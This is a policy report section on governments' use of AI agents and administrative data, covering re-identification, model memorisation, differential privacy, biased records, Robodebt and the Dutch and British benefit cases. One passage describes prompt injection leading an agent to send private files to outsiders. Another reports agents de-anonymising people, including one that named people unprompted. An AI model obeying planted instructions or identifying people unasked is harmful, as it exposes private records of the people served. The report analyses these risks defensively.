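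California accepted such an offer on 4 December 2026, months after making a similar deal for Anthropic's Claude (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*). Having two suppliers makes it easier to leave either one. But a free licence with usage charges can become expensive once an agent is heavily used, and a discount can end after staff have come to depend on the tool. The Massachusetts Legislature's *House Docket, No. 6293* (2026), a bill filed in August, warns that speed and nominal prices can let the state acquire AI without competitive evaluation. It also argues that a vendor's demonstration, run under conditions the vendor chose, does not test how a system will work for the state.

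### Publicly owned AI or commercial partners

Public ownership would address several of these concerns. A government that ran its own model could choose the training data, keep the model available if a supplier changed its plans, and protect it from foreign orders to a vendor. It could also use the model to answer questions about people's files without handing those files to a company. Public institutions have already built a language model in Switzerland, where two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025 with open weights and training methods.

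The main argument for commercial partners is quality. The leading companies have more money, computing power and specialist staff than almost any public body, and a national model that misinterprets a disabled claimant's question does not help her. Companies also spread the cost of security and upgrades over many customers. According to The Shoestring, Massachusetts spent $31 million on computers for its data commons and other AI work, excluding electricity and staff. That equals about seven years of payments under the OpenAI contract. The comparison is rough, because researchers would use the machines for many other things, but it shows why renting is attractive.

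Public ownership also does not remove the danger of reuse. A ministry that owned the model, the memory and the records could reuse all of them without an outside company's cooperation. It would need as much independent supervision as a vendor, and perhaps more.

A public body can use different models for different work. For sensitive files, it can run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. The Mexican state of Tlaxcala, for example, runs its assistant on a state server. For questions that involve no personal records, it can rent a stronger commercial model. In either case, it should own the agent's memory, the logs and the connections to its databases, because these hold the details of people's lives and are the hardest to replace. The model is easier to replace, and a better one will probably be available before a three-year contract ends.

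## Identifying people from de-identified records and trained models

Someone who already knows a few facts about a person may be able to find that person's record in de-identified data, and a model trained on the records may output parts of them. Statistical methods can reduce both risks, with some loss of accuracy, but they help little when an agent has to open one person's real file.

### Why a few ordinary facts are enough

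Suppose a hospital publishes the records of all 50,000 residents of a town, without names but with each person's birth date and sex. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes make about 58,400 combinations. If *N* people are spread evenly over *C* combinations, the chance that nobody else shares a given person's combination is about

*e^(−N/C)*

For the town, *N/C* is about 0.86, so about 42% of residents are unique. Anyone who knows such a resident's birthday and sex can find their record with certainty. For the other residents, a searcher could pick at random among the matching records. Over the whole town, the searcher would be right about 67% of the time.

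If the records also show which of ten schools each person attended, there are 584,000 possible combinations, and about 92% of residents have a unique one. Knowing only the school would narrow the search to about 5,000 people. But each new fact multiplies the number of combinations, so facts that reveal little separately can identify someone together.

This calculation assumes that birth dates, sexes and schools are evenly spread and unrelated to one another. Real towns have fewer 79-year-olds than 40-year-olds, and twins share a birthday and usually a school. Uneven numbers would normally lower the overall share of people with a unique combination of these details, but make the very old easier to find. The calculation also assumes that the records are accurate and that the searcher knows the person is in them.

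Administrative data contain many such facts. The dates of two operations, for example, can be as distinctive as a birthday.

### The Australian health claims

In August 2016, Australia's Department of Health published the medical billing records of a tenth of the population online, about 2.9 million people according to *Health Data in an Open World* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2017). Some of the bills went back to 1984.

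According to the country's privacy regulator (OAIC, 2018), the department had taken several precautions: it gave years of birth instead of full dates, merged the states and territories into four regions, removed patients over 100 and very rare services, and moved each patient's dates by up to 14 days.

Culnane and colleagues at the University of Melbourne read the department's description of how it had scrambled doctors' ID numbers. From this they guessed the method and reversed it. The department withdrew the data on 8 September, the day it learned of this, but by then people had downloaded the files about 1,500 times.

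Patients could be identified by matching known facts about them, without any code-breaking. Teague looked for her own record and found 17,310 women with her year of birth. Only 59 of them had given birth in the same two years as her, and 23 of those were in her home state. When she entered her children's exact birthdays, allowing for the shifted dates, no record matched. She was not in the sample, but those facts would have singled out her record if she had been.

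The researchers then searched for public figures, using births, football injuries and operations reported online. Their 43 searches produced seven unique matches, and they thought three or four of these were probably right. A record of a tuberculosis test also seemed to belong to a senator, but national statistics showed four such tests in the same state, period and age group, so the record could have been someone else's.

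Ordinary patients were exposed too. More than 55,000 mothers had a unique combination of their own year of birth and their children's dates of birth. A health insurer could instead have searched by a patient's yearly total of medical benefits, which was unique for nearly 900,000 of the 2.1 million patients with records in 2014.

The OAIC found that the department had broken privacy law, because doctors were reasonably identifiable and its checks before publication were inadequate. But it concluded that patients were not reasonably identifiable. It reasoned that a searcher would need to know something unusual about a patient or a great deal of their medical history, and could rarely rule out that someone among the 90% of Australians outside the sample had the same details. The Melbourne team rejected this conclusion in *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019), where they also reported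 identifying people in a second dataset, released by the state of Victoria.

The regulator was probably right about a stranger looking up a random patient. But a former husband who knows his children's birthdays is much better placed to identify his ex-wife, and he may act on a match without being certain of it. The argument about lookalikes also depends on the data being a sample. Culnane and colleagues estimated that the same searches in a file of the whole population would have produced 30 or 40 very confident identifications, and many proposals for training AI involve files that cover nearly everyone.

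### How sure a searcher can be

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, tested the claim that sampling protects people. Their statistical model learns from a sample how common each trait is and how traits go together, such as age and marital status. From this it estimates *p*, the probability that a random person has a particular combination of traits. In a population of *n* people, the chance that someone with that combination is unique is then

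*(1 − p)^(n−1)*

The formula for the town is the special case in which every combination is equally likely.

The researchers tested the model on 210 populations built from census and survey data, for which they knew which people were unique. Even when the model had 1% of the records, its estimates of the share of unique people were off by about four percentage points on average. When it gave a person more than a 95% chance of being unique, it was wrong about 7% of the time.

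They also applied the model to a case from the 1990s, in which the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the medical record of the governor of Massachusetts using his ZIP code, birth date and sex. The model estimated a 77% chance that the match was correct. If the record had also shown that he had five children, the chance would have been 99.8%.

The best-known figure from Rocher and colleagues' paper is that 15 demographic traits would be enough to correctly identify 99.98% of Americans. They calculated it for the population of Massachusetts, so applying it to all Americans overgeneralizes the result. The calculation also assumes that the searcher knows all 15 traits without error. Few neighbours would, but a company might, since the data broker Experian once sold access to a file with 248 attributes for each of 120 million American households (Rocher and colleagues give the number as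 people, not households).

Barth-Jones and El Emam (2015), objecting to a similar study of credit-card records, had already pointed out that someone who is unique in a sample is often not unique in the wider population. In a simulation described by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, 90% of people in a 5% sample were unique even though less than 1% of the population was. The 2019 method addresses this objection by estimating uniqueness in the whole population. It doesn't address their other objection, that a risk estimate should include how likely anyone is to try to re-identify people.

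The share of unique records can also understate the risk of re-identification. Jiang, Mosquera and colleagues point out in *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* (2022) that if every record matched exactly one other, none would be unique, yet someone trying to identify a person would guess right half the time. Health Canada and the European Medicines Agency use a limit of 9% for this risk, or about one in eleven.

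### Language models make the search cheaper

Matching records to people used to take an expert and a purpose-built program. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether AI agents could do it from plain instructions. They used film ratings that Netflix had released without names. Each agent got two of one person's ratings, with the dates and some of the scores altered, and had to find that person among 1,000 anonymous users.

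An agent running GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time and one running Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the older, hand-built method. With eight ratings, both agents and the older method succeeded at least 97% of the time.

A pool of 1,000 people is much smaller than a country, and a technique's accuracy can fall quickly as the pool grows. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) gives an example of a technique that identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000. The paper's formula predicts only about 21% in a group of 10,000. Other techniques lose much less accuracy, so a custodian needs to test at more than one size before deciding that a risk is small or large.

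Agents can also identify people by searching the open web, without a fixed pool of candidates. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers from summaries of the users' posts. From these summaries, an agent with web search correctly named 226 users and misidentified 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 a person. These users had not hidden their identities, so they were probably easier to find than most anonymous users.

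The same researchers tested the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some details. They judged that it had correctly identified nine of 33 scientists, though they could not confirm every match. *AgentDoxx* (2026) describes an earlier attempt in which a researcher named Li identified six of 24 scientists by matching their projects to published papers.

Agents can also name people when nobody has asked them to. Ko and colleagues gave Claude 4.5 a set of 20 constructed cases, presented as ordinary analysis, and it linked the anonymous data to the right person in 16 of them. Telling agents to protect privacy reduced this but also made them worse at the task. An official who asks an agent to summarise de-identified case files could therefore receive a name without asking for one, especially if the agent can search the web.

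None of these tests used government records, and a table of codes gives an agent less information than years of forum posts. Doctors' notes and the plain-text biographies that researchers have made from Dutch registers are much closer to what the agents handled. A relational agent's memory would be closer still, because it would consist largely of what people say about their own lives.

### What a trained model can reveal

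A language model may learn to reproduce a passage exactly if the passage appears many times in its training data, and someone who types the beginning may get the rest. Medical notes are prone to this because doctors copy text from one visit's note into the next, repeating the same sentences about the same patient.

A searcher who already has a record may instead want to know whether the model was trained on it. Models tend to give a higher probability to text they were trained on. The searcher can compare the model's probability for the record with that of a similar model that was not trained on it, and a much higher probability from the first model suggests that the record was in its training data. The record's presence there reveals a diagnosis if the developers trained only on patients of an HIV clinic, but almost nothing if they trained on the whole population.

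The most detailed recent test on health records is *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026). The researchers further trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of small American family practices. They then asked it to write notes about particular patients, giving it different amounts of starting information.

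When they supplied only facts that an acquaintance might know, such as age, marital status and job, the model copied very little and revealed diagnoses no better than chance. But when they supplied the patient's name and birth date, the date of the last visit, the doctor's name and the practice's location, the model copied text from that patient's notes in 95.9% of its replies. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.91 at revealing which patients had had an abortion and 0.82 at revealing which had HIV.

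The researchers compared these patients with similar ones whose notes were not in the model's training data, to check that the model was not just predicting from age and sex. They also found that 36% of the copied text was standard wording, such as a list of symptoms the patient did not have, so counting copied words would exaggerate the harm.

Ronaghi and colleagues tested something close to a worst case, since they left names in the notes and chose only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis. Removing names and birth dates before training should make it harder to ask about a particular patient, but this experiment can't show by how much. They also cite a 2021 study by Lehman and colleagues, who failed to extract much from an older kind of model trained on hospital records. That result offers little reassurance to anyone building an agent now, because the older model filled in missing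 words and did not write whole notes.

The details used to extract the notes are available to billing clerks and to anyone in the household who sees an appointment reminder. A violent partner could try to get the notes by entering these details into a public agent built on such a model, without breaking into any database.

### How an agent with live access can disclose a record

An agent that looks up records can reveal them even if its model learned nothing from them. The simplest case is when it answers the wrong person. If a woman's former husband still knows her password, the agent may mistake him for her and tell him her new address. The agent may also retrieve too much. A mother who asks about her son's disability allowance might receive a summary that includes his father's medical history, because both were in the household's file.

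In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or uploaded letter that an agent reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. An agent that can open private files and send messages could then send a file to an outsider. Jenkins and colleagues list prompt injection among the emerging threats to agents, but their report collects experts' judgements and does not measure how often it happens.

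An agent's logs can also expose the records. Investigators need logs to find out why an agent made a mistake, but Jenkins and colleagues point out that the logs of a medical agent may contain intimate details about patients. They suggest limiting who can read each layer of the log and deleting routine entries sooner than evidence of an incident.

Telling the model to keep secrets is a weak defence, since it can misread the instruction or follow a hidden one instead. It is safer for the custodian's database to limit which files each login can open. If the agent uses a mother's login that opens only her own and her son's files, no wording can make it retrieve a neighbour's. The agency can also block the agent from sending anything to an outside address while it has a private file open.

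### Grouping records and making artificial ones

The oldest way to protect released data is to make records less exact, so that each person's record looks the same as several others. If the hospital in the town of 50,000 published years of birth instead of full dates, there would be only 1,600 combinations of birth year, sex and school. On average, about 31 people would share each combination, and almost nobody would have a unique one.

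Longer records quickly remove this protection. If every resident had one operation in the past ten years and the file gave its date, there would be 5.84 million possible combinations, and 99% of residents would be unique again. A group can also fail to protect its members if they all share a secret. If all 31 people in a group have had treatment for addiction, a searcher who knows that someone is in the group learns of their treatment without having to identify their record.

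The custodian can also blur the dates, but in the Australian data, moving them by up to 90 days would still have left more than 9,000 mothers unique and would have made the dates too inaccurate for many studies of pregnancy. The custodian could instead remove the records of unusual people, such as women who give birth in their late forties, but a model trained on the remaining records would learn nothing about them.

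To make synthetic data, a developer fits a model to the real records and uses it to generate records of invented people. The method works well for common patterns, as it did for the version of Delphi-2M trained on synthetic histories.

Small groups are harder to synthesize well. If only twelve children in the real data have a rare condition, the generator may copy their records closely, which exposes them, or blend them with other children's records, which makes the synthetic data wrong. Whoever publishes the data has to test for both problems, because synthetic data isn't guaranteed to be private or accurate. It is most clearly useful for testing an agent before it is used with real people, since the data doesn't need to be statistically perfect for that.

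### Training without moving the records

Federated learning lets several hospitals train one model without pooling their patient records. A coordinator sends each hospital a copy of the model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records and returns the new weights. The coordinator averages them, usually giving more influence to hospitals with more patients, then sends out the averaged model, and the process repeats many times.

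Federated learning removes the need for a central database that a thief could steal or a minister could reuse. It suits federated platforms such as Canada's VITAL. But the finished model can still memorize records, and someone who sees the weights that a single hospital returns may also be able to infer something about that hospital's patients.

The shared model can be less accurate when hospitals code the same illness differently or treat very different patients. A remote hospital with 500 of the network's 100,000 patients would have 0.5% of the influence on each average. The shared model might still serve that hospital's patients better than one trained on those 500 alone, but the hospital should test how accurate it is for them before using it.

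### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy has an exact definition. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one includes a particular person's data and the other does not. A computation *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

*Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]*

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0, the person's data make no difference at all, so the result is useless. At ε = 1, including them can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. (In practice, AI developers often use a looser version that allows a small probability of exceeding the limit.)

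The inequality also limits what an observer can learn about whether someone was in the data. Suppose the observer starts with a belief of π that she was. After seeing the result, the observer's belief can be at most

*e^ε π / (e^ε π + 1 − π)*

With a starting belief of 1%, the limits are as follows.

| ε | Highest possible belief after seeing the result |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 36% |
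| 8 | 97% |

An ε of 1 leaves an observer nearly as unsure as before, while an ε of 8 permits near-certainty. These are worst cases, and real attacks may achieve much less. Because the guarantee depends so much on ε, an agency that announces "differential privacy" without giving the value tells the public very little about how well their records are protected.

The strength of the privacy guarantee also depends on whether ε applies to each record or each person. Patients in the test by Ronaghi and colleagues had an average of 14 notes each. If a developer applied an ε of 1 to each note instead of each patient, the guarantee for a patient with 14 notes would weaken to ε = 14.

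Differential privacy cannot stop a model from learning general facts that affect a person. If a model learns that children with cerebral palsy often need hip surgery, an insurer could apply that finding to a boy whose record was not in the training data. His family might object, but excluding his record does not protect him from this inference.

### What the noise costs

A statistician can make a count, such as the number of children in a district with a certain condition, differentially private by adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 divided by ε. At ε = 1, that standard deviation is negligible next to a count of 10,000 but is nearly a quarter of a count of six.

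Each additional result increases the noise needed to stay within the same total ε. If the same children appear in 100 tables and the agency wants a total ε of 1, the simplest approach gives each table an ε of 0.01 and noise of about 141. The count of six then becomes meaningless, while a count of 10,000 is typically off by about 1%. Better methods can reduce the noise, but counts of small groups still have the largest percentage errors.

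Training a model can follow the same principle. At each step, the software limits how far one person's records can move the weights, then adds noise to the combined change. Noise that barely affects a pattern found in a million people may hide one found in only twelve, so the developer has to choose between protecting those twelve people's privacy and learning from their records.

The alternatives to differential privacy can be worse, though. Sen cites Abowd and colleagues (2025), who showed that people could be identified from published results of the 2010 US census. They also found that differential privacy, which the Census Bureau used in 2020, protected people better than the older practice of swapping records between areas and damaged the data less than other workable options. Statistics Canada is studying similar methods for its own census.

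### When the agent needs the real record

Aggregate statistics, synthetic data and federated learning don't protect the records an agent reads while helping someone. If a mother asks whether her son qualifies for a grant, the agent needs the family's real records to answer. Federated learning applies only to how developers train the model, so it doesn't restrict which records the agent opens afterwards.

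Differential privacy does not work here because it requires the result to be nearly the same whatever one person's record contains, but the answer to her question must depend on her son's record. If the hospital's yes-or-no reply had to meet the standard at ε = 1, it would be wrong about 27% of the time. At ε = 8, it would be wrong about once in 3,000 replies, but anyone who saw it could be almost certain of the diagnosis.

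An agency can still use these methods to train the agent's model or to publish statistics about how people use the agent. For the lookup itself, the agency has to rely on identity checks, narrow requests and limits on data retention.

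## Who is missing from the records and who bears the errors

An agent that reads a family's real record can help only as far as the record is right, and some people's records are much worse than others'. Families who depend on public services have long files, while people an office turned away may have none. Other entries are accurate but are used to measure the wrong thing. Collecting more data can fill an empty file, but it can also make a long file more misleading, and it doesn't fix entries that are used to measure the wrong thing.

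### Long files, empty files and misleading entries

Suppose two fathers become depressed after losing their jobs. The first uses his savings to pay for a private therapist and a nanny, so no government database records his illness. The second goes to a public clinic, claims benefits and asks the council for help with childcare, which creates three files. A model trained on such files could learn to treat asking for help as a sign of danger to children. An agent might then treat the second family as troubled and the first as fine, although the children's situations are the same. In 2018 the political scientist Virginia Eubanks made this criticism of the tool that scores families in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

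Over-recording can affect a whole people. In Canada's 2021 census, Indigenous children made up 7.7% of children under 15 but 53.8% of those in foster care. Part of the gap comes from poverty and the lasting damage of residential schools, and part may come from which families social workers investigate. A model trained on the case files could not separate these causes.

People are missing from the records when an office refuses them, when they stay away, or when they can't reach it. A mother might avoid the council because she fears social workers will take her children. An agent that found no claims or visits would wrongly infer that her family needs nothing.

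Canadian tax files have a large gap of this kind. Jennifer Robson and Saul Schwartz estimated in 2020 that 10% to 12% of Canadians do not file a return, and that working-age non-filers missed about $1.7 billion in benefits in 2015. One of the datasets that Anindya Sen would open to AI developers follows people who file taxes. A model trained on it would learn about poverty only from poor people who file. (Some missing people are well off, such as pupils at private schools, and others have opted out.)

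An entry can also be true and still mislead. A clinic may record that a boy "did not attend" three appointments. Perhaps the letters went to an old address, or his mother had nobody to look after her other children. An agent that treated the code as a measure of how much she cares would infer that she neglects her son, and more years of the same code would strengthen that inference. To prevent this, the clinic would have to record why he missed the appointments.

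### When spending stood in for illness

The best-known study of a misleading measure is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). It examined a commercial tool that an American hospital used to pick patients for extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year.

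The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the tool's developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year, which was easier to measure. They left race out of the data. The researchers compared the tool's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

The tool predicted cost fairly, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, but the Black patients were sicker. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, probably because of trouble getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and discrimination. If the tool had scored equally sick patients equally, the Black share of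 those it enrolled automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A count of diagnoses also has a weakness, since a doctor has to see a patient to record a diagnosis. The researchers had good reason to check blood pressure and blood tests, and these also showed that Black patients were in worse health at the same score.

The share of Black patients in the highest-risk group depended heavily on what the model was trained to predict. It was 14.1% when the researchers trained a new model to predict cost, and 26.7% when they trained one on the same data to predict flare-ups of chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the problem on its own national data and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which cut the measured bias by 84%.

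Human review had raised the share of Black patients much less. Doctors could add patients whom the tool had not enrolled automatically, but only 19.2% of the patients who ended up in the program were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among people with the same scores. A government that relies on staff to catch an agent's mistakes should expect them to miss this kind, because each case looks reasonable by itself.

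In social services, an agent could make the same error by treating the hours of home care a disabled boy received last year as the hours he needs. If he was on the waiting list and received none, the agent would treat him as needing none.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong by misreading accurate tax records. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared those records with the earnings that people on benefits had reported, to find overpayments. People reported their income every fortnight, but the scheme used the tax office's yearly totals. Information Age reports that the scheme divided each total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. The scheme first wrote to people asking them to confirm or correct their income, usually online. If they did not reply or could not supply the details, it used the average and automatically raised a debt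 when that was higher than the income they had reported.

Suppose a student spent half the year on benefits with no earnings, then earned A$26,000 from a job in the other half, and reported everything correctly. Averaging her earnings over the year assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, so if she missed the letter, the scheme would treat her as having hidden A$13,000 while claiming. According to an expert report to the later public inquiry, summarised by Austaxpolicy, students were especially exposed to this error because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

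The Royal Commission found that Australia's Robodebt scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the legal rules for calculating income, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a short official summary. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the number of people affected at about 450,000, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts it at more than 500,000. Some went without food or fell deep into debt, and some died by suicide.

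The government reduced the debts to zero in 2020, and those affected received about A$112 million in compensation in 2022. Lawyers later appealed, using evidence from the inquiry that officials had tried to mislead investigators. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The lawyers running the scheme expected to make the first payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start paying in mid-2028 those who chose an individual assessment. The Department of Social Services promises in *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* that the money will not count as income for people on benefits, whose payments it might otherwise have reduced.

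About 125,000 people registered for the new settlement, fewer than a third of those affected. Some of the others may not have been eligible. But people who have moved house, distrust the agency or struggle with forms are the most likely to miss a deadline, so a scheme that requires registration can leave out the people the original error hurt most.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations. Several would apply directly to agents: agencies should tell people in plain language when they automate decisions, publish the rules so that experts can check them, and give people a clear way to ask for a review.

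The commission also recommended that Services Australia stop markers of a person's vulnerability from expiring automatically, and that staff speak to the person before removing one. This complicates the usual advice to delete an agent's old notes to protect privacy, because an agent without a record that a man was homeless might treat his failure to reply as a refusal to cooperate.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

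In the Netherlands, officials treated small mistakes as fraud. Between 2004 and 2019, the tax office stopped parents' childcare benefits and ordered them to repay the full amount, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The tax office admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality. For part of this period, it also used a scoring model that treated whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a risk factor. In 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

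Officials shared the details of supposed fraudsters across government departments, so one office's false label could affect how others treated a family. Parents lost their homes and marriages broke up. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, though the debts may have caused only some of these removals. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

By January 2024, 68,376 people had come forward, and the finance ministry had recognised 33,335 of them as victims, each entitled to €30,000 (DutchNews.nl, 2024). A year later, a committee warned that compensating everyone fully might take 15 to 20 years (NL Times, *Benefits scandal compensation could take 20 years if gov't doesn't intervene*, 2025). In a 2026 letter to parliament (the Staten-Generaal), the Dutch government kept its aim of finishing the financial compensation by the end of 2027.

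At least 20,000 parents seem to have wrongly received compensation, according to findings by the newspaper NRC reported in NL Times (2026). Officials had assumed that their records of letters sent to parents were incomplete, so they believed parents who said a letter had never arrived. The ministry did not explicitly deny NRC's finding, but said it could not judge the number without reassessing every file.

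Believing the parents was reasonable after years of false accusations. It was also expensive, because officials who cannot trust their own log of letters cannot work out whom they harmed. A government that introduces agents should therefore keep an exact record of what each agent read and told people, with limits to protect privacy.

### Britain's fraud model for benefit advances

Britain has published unusually detailed figures about a system still in use. People who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. A model scores these requests for the risk of fraud, and staff at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) review those it rates as high risk. DWP says in the government's register of algorithms that the model uses features of the claim and was trained on the outcomes of past requests. The department withholds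 many other details to avoid helping fraudsters.

DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compares how often the model referred people from different groups and how often staff then refused them the advance. DWP counts a referral as correct if staff refused it. A figure of 2 means the outcome was twice as likely for that group as for the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
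|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

(People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.)

A little arithmetic shows who bears the errors. If the model refers a share *r* of a group's requests and a share *p* of those referrals are correct, then the share of requests that it refers needlessly is

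*r(1 − p)*

For non-UK nationals, *r* was 2.27 times as high as for UK nationals and *p* was about the same, so they were roughly 2.3 times as likely to face a needless review. For people aged 55 to 65, *r* was 2.8 times as high as for people aged 35 to 44 and *p* was lower, so they were more than 2.8 times as likely to face one. Equal accuracy may mean that the model found more fraud among requests from non-UK nationals, but honest applicants in that group still faced more checks.

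DWP judged concerns about discrimination to be minimal because a person makes every decision and the median delay for an approved request was one day. A one-day delay does far less harm than a false debt, though it matters to someone with no money for food. Refusals are also an imperfect measure of fraud, since an honest applicant may fail to produce a document. If staff refuse such people, the model can learn to refer others like them.

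DWP promised to retrain the model, and people it refuses can apply again. The assessment offers no compensation. DWP published the assessment after the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used freedom-of-information rules to obtain an earlier analysis that also found disparities by age and nationality (Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*).

The official monitor of EU citizens' rights in Britain closed its inquiry in August 2026, after DWP assured it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model (IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026)). That assurance does not explain the gap, because other features of a claim may be more common among foreign nationals, just as spending differed between Black and White patients assessed by a tool that never used race.

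DWP could test its Universal Credit anti-fraud model for discrimination on only one of nine legally protected characteristics, age, because too few of the people the model referred had answered optional questions about the others. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes Amnesty International's warning that such systems may be "untestable for discrimination". Trendall also reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests.

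### What carries over to agents

Robodebt matched records, while the Dutch and British models scored people. None of them was a relational agent, so their error rates can't be used to estimate how often an agent would be wrong, but the causes of their errors apply to agents too. An agent that worked out a student's benefits by averaging her yearly income would repeat Robodebt's mistake. Robodebt asked people to check their income but used the average when they did not answer. An agent could make answering easier by asking the student in conversation when she worked and which payslips she still had. That would help only if the agency let her answer outweigh the file and did not treat silence as agreement.

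There is still little evidence on language models in this field. The OECD's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence in Social Security* describes agencies in France and Italy as still testing and piloting AI. But two British studies of social care show how a model can add errors of its own.

Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics (2025) copied an English council's care notes about 617 people, swapped each person's sex in the copy, and asked language models to summarise both versions, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more strongly than women's, and used words such as "disabled" and "complex" more often for men. Meta's Llama 3 did not show this pattern. If a council allocated care based on Gemma's summaries, women could receive less than men with the same needs. Newer models may behave differently, and an agency can repeat this test on any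 model before using it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reported in 2026 on interviews with social workers who use AI to transcribe and summarise meetings. The social workers valued the time it saved, but one described a summary that mentioned suicidal thoughts though the client had never talked about suicide. Interviews can't show how common such errors are. Even a rare one could do lasting damage if the social worker missed it, because an agent reading the file five years later would have no reason to doubt it.

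### When the harm falls on a group

In the 1980s, a Canadian researcher collected blood from more than 800 Nuu-chah-nulth people on Vancouver Island to study arthritis, and later used the samples to study their ancestry, which the donors had not agreed to. Asking each donor to consent to the new study would have solved only part of the problem, because a finding about where the Nuu-chah-nulth came from concerns every member of the group, including those who never gave blood.

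An AI model could do similar harm. If it learned from child-welfare files to associate First Nations families with risk, it could rate a First Nations mother as a danger to her children even if she had kept her own file out of the training data.

First Nations in Canada have a set of principles for this problem, called OCAP, which dates from 1998. The First Nations Information Governance Centre, a non-profit body, promotes them. Each has a fairly direct meaning for AI:

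- **Ownership:** a First Nation owns information about its community collectively, much as a person owns personal information. It could therefore expect a say in who may sell or license a model built from that information.
- **Control:** First Nations decide how others collect, use and share the information. They would approve the purpose of a model before training and could refuse a new purpose later.
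- **Access:** First Nations can obtain data about themselves, whoever holds them. For a model, this should include how often it is wrong about their members.
- **Possession:** First Nations keep physical control of the data, which makes the other rights easier to enforce. Developers might have to train the model on a server that the nation runs.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019 for Indigenous peoples worldwide. Under CARE, a use of data should benefit the people concerned, so a secure and lawful project could still fail to meet the principles. OCAP is specific to First Nations; Inuit and Métis organisations have their own approaches.

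In Ontario, an agreement between the research institute ICES and the Chiefs of Ontario, which represents First Nations in the province, applies OCAP to administrative data. Under the agreement, researchers need First Nations' approval to use health records that identify people as First Nations. The same process could cover a request to train a model.

First Nations organisations have also joined the debate about AI law. The Assembly of First Nations complained in 2023 that Ottawa had not consulted First Nations on the AI law in Bill C-27, and the First Nations Technology Council sent a brief to a Senate study in March 2026. The Senate committee's interim report urges the government to consider Indigenous peoples' rights to "own, govern, use, and control their data" (Senate of Canada). "AI for All" says the federal government can develop shared training standards for Indigenous data, but its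 one key action on Indigenous AI concerns language and culture, not benefit or child-welfare files (ISED). It would build on existing efforts including First Languages AI Reality, a project at the Montreal institute Mila that develops speech recognition for Indigenous languages.

Collective control can conflict with what an individual member wants. A First Nations woman living in Toronto may want an agent's help although her nation's leaders oppose the project, and she may feel that they do not speak for her. A sensible compromise would let her nation decide whether anyone may train a model on its members' records, and let her decide whether an agent may retrieve her own.

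### The case for using the data

Keeping a group's records out of AI can also harm the group. A model trained on few records of children from remote communities is likely to be less accurate for them, and the noise added to protect privacy obscures small groups first. Without data on ethnicity, DWP cannot check whether its model is unfair to ethnic minorities. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias in the American tool and help correct it only because a hospital let them link data on race, spending and health.

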